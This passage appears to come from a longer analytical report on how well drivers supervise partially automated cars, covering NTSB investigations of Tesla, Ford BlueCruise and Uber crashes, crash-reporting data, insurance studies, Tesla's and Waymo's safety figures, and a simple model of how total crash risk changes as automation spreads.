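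The driver killed in Mountain View had told his family that Autopilot had previously steered towards the barrier he hit, yet he had a game running on his phone as he approached it on the day of the crash. His case runs against the hopeful idea, drawn from Fridman and colleagues' recordings, that drivers who know a system's weak spots will pay attention there. One counterexample does not refute that idea, since most of the drivers they recorded apparently did pay attention.

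The NTSB concludes that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in any of these crashes, including the two involving Fords. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that it could not establish how much experience the Philadelphia driver had with the car. For the other drivers, the conclusion is a reason to doubt that better instruction alone would have helped.

Dekker and Hollnagel's objection, that complacency only renames the failure it is meant to explain, applies to some of these findings. In the Williston, Culver City and Delray Beach cases, investigators inferred that the driver had stopped paying attention because the driver did not respond to an obvious hazard. A driver who was watching and expected the car to brake, like some of those in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, would have left much the same evidence. The San Antonio gaze data and the Mountain View phone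 data are more useful because they provide evidence of what the driver was doing apart from the failure to respond.

### The test operator in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a system meant to eventually drive without a person, and in the meantime it paid operators to sit behind the wheel and intervene. The case therefore tests the idea that supervision fails mainly because private owners are untrained and no one makes sure they supervise.

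The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. About 1.2 seconds before impact, it calculated that a collision was imminent, but it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms were common. The company had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off while Uber's system was driving.

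The operator was looking down for most of the final six seconds and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Her phone was streaming a television show, and investigators concluded that she had been watching it. Her lawyers later argued that she had been reading work messages on a company phone.

If the lawyers were right, the distraction came partly from the job. Either way, Uber had made the job harder some months earlier by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB put the operator's distraction first in its statement of probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

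Uber's one-second delay and Ford's 65 mph threshold both limited automatic braking to avoid needless stops. Both companies relied on a person to handle the real hazards that these limits let through, which can be reasonable if the person watches reliably. In Tempe and San Antonio, the person was looking at a screen when the car held back from acting on a hazard or could not act on it.

The Tempe crash shows that paying someone to watch does not guarantee that they will. It is weaker evidence of how well professional supervision can work, because Uber did little to check whether its operators were watching. An employer can review footage, limit shifts and put a second person in the car, none of which is practical for a private owner.

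### First reports and videos

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver and Tesla each had an interest in avoiding blame. The driver told police that a driver assistance feature had been on, according to Reuters' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*. Tesla's head of self-driving responded that the driver had overridden it by fully pressing the accelerator.

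Less than four weeks later, in July, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) supported Tesla's account. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then manually overridden it, so the Katy crash should not be counted as a failure of automation. The local news site Covering Katy quotes the finding that the accelerator was at 100 percent and the car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

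Fortune (2026) reported that the finding suggested the software was not to blame. That is the natural reading, but the investigation is still preliminary, and pedal data cannot show why the driver pressed the accelerator. The driver may have simply mistaken one pedal for the other. Or people may be more likely to press the wrong pedal when they take over after resting their feet, in which case the automation would have contributed indirectly. There is no evidence for this in the Katy crash so far.

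A similar case occurred five years earlier near Spring, Texas, where two men died in a Tesla Model S. A local officer announced that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB (2021) warned against drawing conclusions about the cause from its preliminary report. The final investigation found that the driver had been in his seat, drunk and speeding.

Early reports rely heavily on what drivers say, and both BlueCruise drivers gave accounts that the data contradict. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The Philadelphia driver said she was going no more than 64 mph. Both may have believed what they said, since people often do not know where they were looking or how fast they were going.

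Similar caution applies to the 43 videos of apparently sleeping Tesla drivers that Krishnamoorthi cited in his September 2026 letter. Seventeen date from 2026, after Tesla had recalled about two million cars in 2023 to improve their checks on driver attention, as Shepardson notes. If even one of these is genuine and the automation was on, a driver can fall asleep despite those checks. Krishnamoorthi also asks whether NHTSA has evaluated what happens when something blocks the cabin camera or drivers use sunglasses or hats to interfere with it. Regulators can find out by testing cars, without knowing how common the behaviour is.

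A clip filmed from the next lane may not show whether the automation is on, or even whether the driver is asleep. In the San Antonio crash, the gaze data show that the driver was looking back and forth between the road and the screen, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. But the image that the Ford stored two seconds before impact would lead most people to guess that he was falling asleep. It shows his head on or near the headrest, his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open.

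The number of videos is also a poor guide to the number of sleeping drivers. People film and post what they find striking, and they have probably started noticing sleeping Tesla drivers more as the topic has become better known. Seventeen videos in part of a year could reflect more drivers sleeping, more Teslas on the road or more people filming.

### The pull of hindsight

Investigators of a crash into a stopped car know that the car was in the lane, but the driver did not expect it and had probably driven thousands of miles without encountering one. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who have been told how an event turned out think that outcome was more likely beforehand than people who have not been told, and that they are largely unaware of this effect. A hazard that looks obvious in a reconstruction may therefore have been easier to miss at the time.

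The NTSB cites an experiment that supports this, in which Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people brief clips of road scenes. When only one scene in a hundred contained a hazard, people missed 57 percent of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. Someone who watches the road continuously sees far more than a brief clip, so the result does not excuse the San Antonio driver's long looks at the screen. But it suggests that he was even less likely to notice a hazard during his short looks at the road than their length implies, because he was not expecting one.

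Investigators can partly correct for hindsight by looking at what other drivers did in the same place without knowing what was coming. In San Antonio, the woman in the Chevrolet narrowly avoided the Honda. In Philadelphia, the driver of the Genesis avoided the stopped cars but lost control and hit the roadside barriers. Their experiences support the conclusion that it was possible to respond, but also show that the hazards were difficult for people who were driving for themselves. Two drivers are too few to estimate how often an attentive person would have succeeded, and they are not a random sample, since investigators had no reason to notice drivers who changed lanes early and calmly.

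### From a mechanism to a rate

A single well-documented crash can show that something is possible. The San Antonio crash shows that a driver can look away for 80 percent of the last five seconds while the car classifies him as attentive. That is enough to conclude that the timer should work differently, even without knowing how often this happens.

Crash reports cannot show how dangerous distraction is, however many of them mention it. That depends also on how often drivers are distracted when they do not crash:

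relative crash rate = (share of crashes with distraction ÷ share of driving time with distraction) / (share of crashes without distraction ÷ share of driving time without distraction)

Suppose investigators find distraction in 90 percent of crashes with partial automation. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on information missing from the crash reports.

| Share of automated driving time spent distracted | Crash rate when distracted, relative to when attentive |
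|---|---|
| 30% | 21 times as high |
| 80% | 2.25 times as high |
| 90% | The same |

Naturalistic recordings can supply the missing share, but only if researchers and investigators define distraction in the same way. The NTSB's cases are also not a random sample, because it chooses a few crashes that look important, and a driver who notices a failure and brakes never becomes a case. The driver failed in every one of these investigations, but this selection makes that almost inevitable, even if drivers caught 99.9 percent of dangerous failures.

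Because of the same gap, no one can tell from these crashes whether BlueCruise makes driving safer or more dangerous. Ford defends it as a convenience feature that meets industry standards, and said in 2025 that 2.5 million vehicles had it, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, three of them fatal. Three fatal crashes among so many vehicles don't establish that the system is safe, because drivers of equipped cars don't necessarily use it and the list is probably incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. Judging the system's safety would require a full count of crashes with BlueCruise on, the miles driven with it, and a comparison with manual driving on the same kinds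 of road.

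## Crash counts, insurance claims and company safety figures

In the United States, the government has an incomplete count of crashes with partial automation on, and carmakers keep most of the mileage data private. Researchers have therefore relied on indirect comparisons to find out whether poor monitoring makes these cars crash more. The independent comparisons have shown neither a clear benefit nor clear harm.

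### The Standing General Order

Since July 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes. For Level 2 cars, the order covers crashes in which the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The crash must also have killed someone or sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A report doesn't mean that the automation caused the crash, or even that it was on at impact.

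By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 percent of the total, according to the NTSB. The next two manufacturers had reported 99 and 60, and no other had reported more than 31. Yet the technology is common in other makes. Lane centering was present in 54 percent of 2023 models from nine large carmakers other than Tesla.

Much of the gap comes from telematics, the wireless link through which a car sends data to its manufacturer. Telematics was the source for 83 percent of Tesla's reports. Ford's telematics does not transmit whether an airbag deployed, and it was the source for at most two of Ford's 35 reports. Without the telematics reports, Tesla's count would be about 415, close to the roughly 430 reports of all kinds from everyone else. (That understates what Tesla would have learned without telematics, since some owners would have reported their crashes anyway.)

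The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, and only because NTSB investigators contacted the company. No federal rule requires a car to record whether its automation was on, so a manufacturer that hears of a crash may still be unable to tell whether it must report the crash. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to automatically notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes.

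Tesla's crash count is incomplete too. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla's telematics can report a crash only if the car has a cellular connection and its antenna survives. The reports mostly cover crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States involve an airbag deployment.

Even a complete count would not give a crash rate, because manufacturers don't have to report mileage. NHTSA warns against using the data to compare manufacturers. IIHS (2026) asked the agency to require monthly mileage by location, keep one record per crash and stop companies from redacting entire descriptions. Consumer Reports, in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, supports NHTSA's proposal to continue the collection for three more years. The reports are still useful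 for spotting defects and for studying what kinds of crashes happen, as Astle and Haus did with 1,375 reports in *Driving with Influence* (2026).

### NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes

NHTSA's most detailed analysis of this kind is its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot (EA22002). Investigators reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They set aside 489 for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault, Autopilot not being fully on or the evidence being inconclusive. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

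| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently cancelled the steering by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The time was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 with ten seconds or more. It was between two and five seconds in 42 crashes and less than two seconds in only eight.

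Most of these drivers therefore had more time than the three seconds in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments. This is surprising because drivers should be most likely to avoid the hazards they can see for longest, so most crashes should involve sudden hazards. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Even so, the drivers had met the requirements of Tesla's driver monitoring system at the time.

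The accidental cancellations involve a different monitoring failure, in which the driver misses a change in what the car is doing. When a driver steered against Autopilot with enough force, it stopped steering but could keep controlling the speed, so a driver who didn't notice could drift out of the lane. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the driver overriding the steering. The other makes that NHTSA tested paused lane centering while the driver steered and then resumed it, so this mistake is less likely in those cars.

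EA22002 is good evidence that inattentive drivers were behind many serious Autopilot crashes, but not that Autopilot increased the number of crashes, because the investigators had no reliable mileage data and no comparison with manual driving. NHTSA says it did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates and also looked at how avoidable the crashes were. Avoidability is a reasonable basis for requiring a better design, since avoidable crashes are worth preventing even in a car that crashes less than average.

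### How the choice of road distorts crash rates

Crashes per mile can also mislead, because people use partial automation mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. If drivers have 1 crash per million miles on highways and 4 per million in cities, a new system that changes neither rate but is used only on highways will still have a lower crash rate than driving on both kinds of road.

| | Share of miles on highways | Share of miles in cities | Crashes per million miles |
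|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 |
| Manual driving | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 |

The system appears to prevent 58 percent of crashes although it prevents none.

The assumed fourfold difference is fairly close to the real one. Interstate highways carried 26 percent of US traffic in 2021 but had 10 percent of the crashes, according to *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study. Other roads therefore had about 3.2 times as many crashes per mile driven as interstates.

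For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Autopilot is intended for highways, so the type of road could explain much of this sixfold difference. Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for freeway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than the company had reported.

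### Nissans and BMWs with and without the system

Cicchino avoided part of this problem by comparing cars equipped with partial automation, whether or not it was switched on, with similar cars that lacked it. She used police reports from 17 states to study Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017. She included only crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane, the types partial automation should be best at preventing.

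Many of the cars without partial automation had emergency features such as automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention, which briefly steers or brakes when a car starts to leave its lane. Comparing partially automated cars with these cars separates the effect of continuous automation from that of the emergency features that come with it. The table gives the crash rate of cars with both partial automation and the relevant emergency feature, divided by the rate of cars with only the emergency feature, so 0.75 means 25 percent fewer crashes per mile.

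| Type of crash | Highways (95% confidence interval) | Roads with limits up to 35 mph (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |

On highways, cars with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's system, had about a quarter fewer of these crashes, but the difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system. Below 37 mph, it steers only when it has a vehicle ahead to follow. If the cars crash less even where the system is probably off, something else about them or their owners must explain at least part of the difference.

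Headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good ones, and their advantage in lane departure crashes on highways was greatest in the dark, at 43 percent. But according to an IIHS summary (2024), better-rated headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15 percent compared with poor ones, so they probably don't explain the whole difference. People who pay extra for partial automation may also be more careful drivers.

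The slow-road comparison is also limited because Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not how it was split between types of road. If ProPILOT owners drove a larger share of their miles on highways, they would have fewer slow-road crashes per total mile because they spent less time on slow roads. Their highway crash rate would also look worse than it was, which could hide part of a real benefit. The study therefore removes the best evidence for a benefit but doesn't show that there is none.

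How often drivers use the system also limits what such a study can detect. If the system is on for a share *u* of highway miles and multiplies the crash rate by *r* while it is on, equipped cars will crash at 1 − *u* + *ur* times the rate of other cars, assuming the miles are otherwise equally risky. In a trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers used it for an average of 8 to 20 percent of highway miles, depending on the version. With *u* at 15 percent, even a system that prevented every crash while on would reduce the overall rate by only 15 percent. This is another reason to doubt that ProPILOT caused the whole 26 percent reduction in rear-end crashes, although the confidence interval includes much smaller effects.

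The BMW results can't rule out either a benefit or a serious harm from poor monitoring. Equipped BMWs had 11 percent fewer lane departure crashes on highways than those with lane departure prevention alone, with a confidence interval from 32 percent fewer to 17 percent more. By the same calculation, if drivers used the system for 15 percent of highway miles, doubling their crash rate while it was on would raise the overall rate by only 15 percent, which is within that interval. Both makes' systems were also early designs that required hands on the wheel.

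### Insurance claims

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, studies insurance claims, which include many minor crashes that never reach the police. *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) was HLDI's first study to separate the effect of partial automation from that of the features sold with it. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT had 12 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 28 to 43 percent fewer of each of three kinds of injury claim. HLDI wrote that early evidence indicated the system was preventing crashes, but warned that it might be premature to credit lane centering.

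The caution was justified, because cars with ProPILOT made up only 2 percent of the data. Only one of the five types of claim showed a statistically significant reduction in frequency. Five independent tests would have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one such result even if the system did nothing.

HLDI repeated the analysis in 2021 with another model year. Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 8 percent fewer property damage claims, but adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT did not reduce claims further.

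Property damage claims for BMWs were 13 percent lower with emergency braking and 25 percent lower when the car also had adaptive cruise control. Partial automation again brought no significant further reduction. Better emergency braking may explain the larger figure, because Cicchino found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a braking system that used a camera as well as radar. On some models this system worked at any speed, while the basic version worked only up to 35 mph.

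An earlier HLDI study did find that Tesla Model S owners made 13 percent fewer claims for damage to their own cars after a software update introduced Autopilot. But the update also added other features, including one to avoid side collisions, and no other type of claim changed significantly.

Insurance claims are a crude measure of partial automation's effect on safety because they do not show what kind of road a crash happened on or whether the automation was on. According to Cicchino, the interstate crashes that partial automation might prevent were only 6 percent of all police-reported crashes in 2021, and they are an even smaller share of insurance claims. A modest benefit or harm could easily go undetected among claims for minor damage, such as scrapes in car parks. IIHS president David Harkey compares partial automation to power windows and heated seats, a convenience with no safety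 benefit. The results so far fit that comparison, but partial automation, unlike those features, can lead drivers to stop watching the road.

### Hands-free systems

There is even less evidence on hands-free driving. *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022), which GM funded, compared Cadillacs that had Super Cruise with Cadillacs that had similar emergency features but no Super Cruise. It found no significant difference in crash risk on the highways where the system works. However, only 18 of the 276 crashes in the analysis involved a car with Super Cruise.

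The researchers were also able to check whether Super Cruise was in use in eight relevant crashes of equipped cars. It was in use around the time of one of them. Owners had it on for about 18 percent of their driving on these roads, so one in eight is roughly what chance would produce. Even zero in eight would have proved little, because if the system made no difference, there would still be a 20 percent chance (0.82⁸) that it was off in all eight crashes.

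Much more data should now be available. GM (2026) announced in April that its customers had driven a billion hands-free miles in nearly 750,000 equipped vehicles. In May, the University of Michigan's transportation research institute published a crash study that, according to GM (2026), covered about 12 million GM vehicles and more than 700,000 crashes. Super Cruise is not among the features the study credits with preventing crashes. Those features include a group of reversing aids, which UMTRI (2026) associates with 86 percent fewer backing crashes.

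Because crashes are rare, researchers sometimes count hard braking instead. LeBlanc's *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* found that cars were less likely to brake hard with Super Cruise on than in manual driving or with adaptive cruise control. This could mean the system keeps a safer distance and gets into fewer emergencies. But if the driver and the automation both miss a hazard, the car doesn't brake at all, as happened in San Antonio and Philadelphia, so less hard braking doesn't prove that drivers are supervising well.

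### Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving

Tesla has far more data than any outside researcher, and it argues that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) makes driving much safer. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports the company's early-2026 count of 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in North America, or one per 5.3 million miles. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* gives slightly older figures, with two points of comparison.

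| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas using Full Self-Driving | 5.1 million |
| Teslas driven manually with active safety features | 2.3 million |
| US average, as calculated by Tesla | 699,000 |

Tesla's claim that the system is seven times safer than the average driver comes from comparing the first row with the last. A Reuters investigation in May 2026, republished by Carrier Management (2026), found this comparison unsound because Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but for the US average it counted every crash after which a vehicle was towed. Tesla had earlier claimed that its cars went ten times as far between crashes with driver assistance on. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, recalculated that figure using airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison and got a factor of about three.

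Benedetti did not accept three as the true figure either, because other problems remained. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average US vehicle is 12.8 years old and so lacks many recent safety features. Tesla also attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on in the five seconds before the crash, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

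In June 2026, senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated these criticisms in a letter to NHTSA and asked the agency to examine Tesla's claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They added that Tesla may receive no data from a crash that destroys the car's communication equipment, so its figures could leave out some of the worst crashes. They also objected that NHTSA doesn't collect the mileage data needed to check a company's figures. Months earlier, Koopman had called Tesla's report "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

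Most of this criticism concerns the comparison with the US average, which exaggerates the benefit of Full Self-Driving. By Tesla's own figures, manually driven Teslas already go 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average vehicle, and Teslas using Full Self-Driving go about 2.2 times as far as manually driven ones. This second comparison is much better, because the cars are similar and the definition of a crash is the same.

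Tesla has also separated the results by road type, which removes most of the road-mix problem. It published these figures in *Article 39*, an evidence dashboard prepared for its application to European regulators, and EVwire reports the figure for highways. The last column below shows how much riskier the manually driven trips would have to be to account for the whole difference if the system had no effect.

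| Road type | Major collisions, compared with manually driven Teslas | Extra risk of manual trips needed to explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Highways | 45% fewer | 1.8 times |
| Arterial roads | 69% fewer | 3.2 times |
| Urban collector roads | 50% fewer | 2.0 times |
| Local streets | 40% fewer | 1.7 times |

Some of the extra risk in manual driving is probably real. Tesla states that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the situation was, and that its results are not causal estimates. The commuters studied by Cooper and colleagues, for example, used automation less in difficult conditions. Drivers who take over because a situation looks dangerous also shift its risk into the figures for manual driving. But nobody has shown that these effects are large enough to explain a threefold difference on arterial roads.

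The five-second rule probably matters less than its critics suggest. In EA22002, the typical frontal crash involved a driver who did little or nothing before impact, and such a crash would count against the system under either rule. The rule matters more when a driver takes over and then loses control. NHTSA studied 55 crashes involving accidental cancellations in detail, and 12 of them did not happen within five seconds of the override.

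Several researchers told Reuters that Tesla's figures do not measure the technology, because a human is supervising it. This is a good reason not to use them as evidence that the car could drive alone. But supervised driving should be judged by the combined performance of driver and car, which includes crashes that happen because drivers fail to monitor the car.

Tesla also offers evidence that its drivers stay attentive. Drivers had received a monitoring warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes by the system. But a monitoring system doesn't warn drivers when it fails to detect their inattention, as happened in the last seconds before both BlueCruise crashes.

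To settle the matter, outside researchers would need Tesla's individual crash and trip records, so they could compare similar drivers on the same roads at the same time of day in the same weather. Better still, a company could switch the feature off for randomly chosen owners or weeks, as Cooper and colleagues did with 30 commuters. Because crashes are so rare, the trial would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, but Tesla owners drive that far with the system in a few months.

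### Waymo's cars, with nobody on board to supervise

Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, so they do not depend on a person in the car to notice a hazard and brake. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, July 2026) reported that the robotaxis had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The comparison covers 2021 to 2024 and about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

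Waymo has to report minor incidents that a private driver would never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read the incident descriptions and kept only crashes a reasonable person would have reported, leaving 64 that involved driverless cars. This took some judgement, and the comparison may still be unfair to Waymo, because people often fail to report crashes that they should. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though that figure is based on few crashes.

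Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Drivers supervising partially automated cars have conspicuously failed to prevent this type of crash. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than into human-driven cars.

Earlier in 2026, David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was safer than an equivalent trip with a human driver (Fortune, 2026). The IIHS study is substantial evidence that Waymo's trips are safer, though it compares cities and years rather than matched trips.

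Waymo's result shows that automated driving can achieve a low crash rate without relying on someone in the car to stay vigilant. It does not mean that a Level 2 car would become safer if its driver stopped supervising. Waymo designed its cars to handle failures without a driver and runs them only in selected areas, whereas a Level 2 car may drive into a stopped vehicle if nobody intervenes.

Comparing Waymo's supervised cars with its driverless ones would give better evidence about the effect of human supervision. A person was supervising the automation in 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes, but the mileage that Waymo supplied covers only driverless operation, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for the supervised cars.

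## How total risk changes as automation spreads

Partial automation can become safer per mile while crashes involving it become more common, because people use it for more miles. The change in total crashes depends on how quickly the systems improve, how much less carefully drivers watch them as a result, and how many miles people drive with them.

### A simple model

Call a failure dangerous if it will cause a crash unless the driver corrects it. Then:

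expected crashes from uncorrected failures = automated miles × dangerous failures per mile × miss probability

Suppose people drive 100 million miles with the automation on, it fails dangerously once every 50,000 miles, and drivers miss one failure in ten. That makes 2,000 dangerous failures and 200 crashes.

Engineers then reduce failures tenfold. If drivers still missed one failure in ten, there would be 20 crashes over the same distance. But some of the laboratory and simulator studies suggest that people tend to monitor a machine less well when it rarely fails. If drivers now miss half of the failures, there will be 100 crashes, half as many per mile as at the start. If people also drive five times as many automated miles, there will be 500 crashes, 2.5 times as many as at the start.

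Other combinations give very different results. Each row below starts from a miss probability of 0.1.

| Reduction in failures per mile | New miss probability | Crashes per mile, relative to the start | Total crashes if miles rise fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.5 | 2.5 times | 12.5 times |
| 10-fold | 0.5 | 0.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 10-fold | 1 | The same | 5 times |
| 50-fold | 1 | 0.2 times | The same |
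| 100-fold | 1 | 0.1 times | 0.5 times |

The first row shows the worst case, in which the system has improved enough for drivers to stop watching but not enough to manage without them. The effect of inattention is limited, because the probability that a driver misses a failure cannot exceed 1. If that probability starts at 0.1, it can rise at most tenfold, so any improvement beyond tenfold lowers crashes per mile even if drivers catch nothing. If drivers start out missing only one failure in 1,000, however, growing inattention could in principle cancel out a thousandfold improvement.

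Drivers can become more complacent as automation improves without becoming more dangerous, although The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* says they become both. The failure rate may fall faster than the probability of missing a failure rises. In the earlier signal detection example, the supervisor of the better machine missed a much larger share of failures, but that machine would still have had about one-thirteenth as many crashes.

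The miss probability can also rise without drivers becoming less attentive, because engineers may fix the easy failures first. Suppose nine out of ten dangerous failures are slow and obvious, and drivers miss 2 percent of them. The tenth is sudden, and drivers miss it 80 percent of the time. Together, the ten failures cause 0.98 crashes on average. If engineers eliminate the nine obvious ones, failures fall tenfold but crashes fall only to 0.8.

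The model counts crashes but doesn't measure injuries. A driver who notices a stopped car late may still brake hard before hitting it, while one who never notices it hits it at full speed. So if drivers pay less attention, deaths could rise even while the number of crashes falls.

### Comparison with the manual driving it replaces

The net effect of automation on crashes is the number of automated miles multiplied by the difference between the automated and manual crash rates on the same trips. Crashes with automation on can increase without automation doing harm, because people would have driven most of those miles anyway and sometimes crashed.

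In the example above, the automated crash rate falls from 2 to 1 per million miles while the distance grows from 100 million to 500 million miles. The table shows the effect of these changes at three invented manual crash rates.

| Manual crashes per million miles on the same trips | Net effect at the start | Net effect after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 more crashes | 250 more crashes |
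| 1.5 | 50 more crashes | 250 fewer crashes |
| 3 | 100 fewer crashes | 1,000 fewer crashes |

Crashes during automated driving rise from 200 to 500 in every row, but whether the public is better off depends entirely on the crash rate in manual driving.

The US road death rate is a benchmark for how reliable a supervised car has to be. About 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). That is one death per 91 million miles. If drivers miss a tenth of the failures that would each kill one person without intervention, an automated car matches the average death rate with one such failure every 9 million miles. If they miss half, it can have only one every 45 million miles.

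Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 760 years to cover the shorter of those distances. So even a system that is no safer than average driving fails lethally too rarely for its drivers to learn from their own experience to expect it. They might still learn from smaller errors, if the system makes them. (As with Tesla's comparison, the average is also a low standard for a modern car on a highway.)

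### What crash rates leave out

A carmaker that counts crashes and miles can estimate the product of the model's last two terms, the rate of dangerous failures and the share that drivers miss, but not either term separately. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.1 million miles with Full Self-Driving. Even if uncorrected failures caused all of these collisions, that figure would be consistent with a dangerous failure every 5,100 miles, of which drivers miss one in 1,000, or with one every 2.5 million miles, of which drivers miss half.

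Under the first possibility, drivers are preventing nearly all potential crashes, so crashes could multiply if they paid less attention. Under the second, inattention could at most double the crash rate. We therefore can't tell from today's crash rate alone how much a future decline in attention would matter.

Neither term has a good direct measurement. According to Electronic Design's *AAA Testing Finds Level 2 ADAS Has "Some Type of Issue"* (2020), the American motoring association AAA found some kind of issue about every 8 miles in a 4,000-mile road test that year. Lane-keeping accounted for 73 percent of the problems. Many of these would not have caused a crash, and the systems have changed since, so the 8-mile figure is not an estimate of how often they fail dangerously today.

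Researchers only have data from staged failures to estimate how likely drivers are to miss a failure. In the Munich simulator experiment, close calls were about twice as common among people whose automation had never needed help, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. The other group had also received warnings for their earlier takeovers, so the experiment did not vary how often the system failed silently.

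### How quickly automated miles are growing

About 28 percent of newly registered vehicles worldwide had partial automation in 2024, according to the market research firm Berg Insight.

In the United States, 34 percent of model-year 2023 cars had the combined Level 2 feature, up from under 1 percent in 2018, according to PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024). Lane centering was on 54 percent, but this overstates the share with partial automation because some cars have lane centering only as a separate feature. PARTS is a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government. Its nine manufacturers cover about 80 percent of the market but do not include Tesla, and its 2023 data stop at the end of July.

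China is well ahead, with Level 2 systems on 62.6 percent of new passenger cars sold there from January to July 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025). Internet Info Agency (2026) puts the share at 70.5 percent for the first half of 2026. China Daily reports that a Chinese technology roadmap projects at least Level 2 on every new car by 2030, although a national roadmap partly reflects what the government wants to happen.

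It takes decades for new cars to replace old ones. In 2023 about 5 percent of registered US vehicles had adaptive cruise control with lane centering, according to HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). HLDI used data from 13 manufacturers to estimate how many buyers chose the feature where it was optional. It expects the share to reach 95 percent only after 2050. The National Safety Council reproduces a newer HLDI forecast, in which the share reaches 24 percent by 2029.

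An increase from 5 to 24 percent in six years is nearly fivefold, so the fivefold growth in miles in the example above is realistic for the United States if owners keep using the feature as much as they do now. IIHS notes that most drivers switch partial automation on only occasionally.

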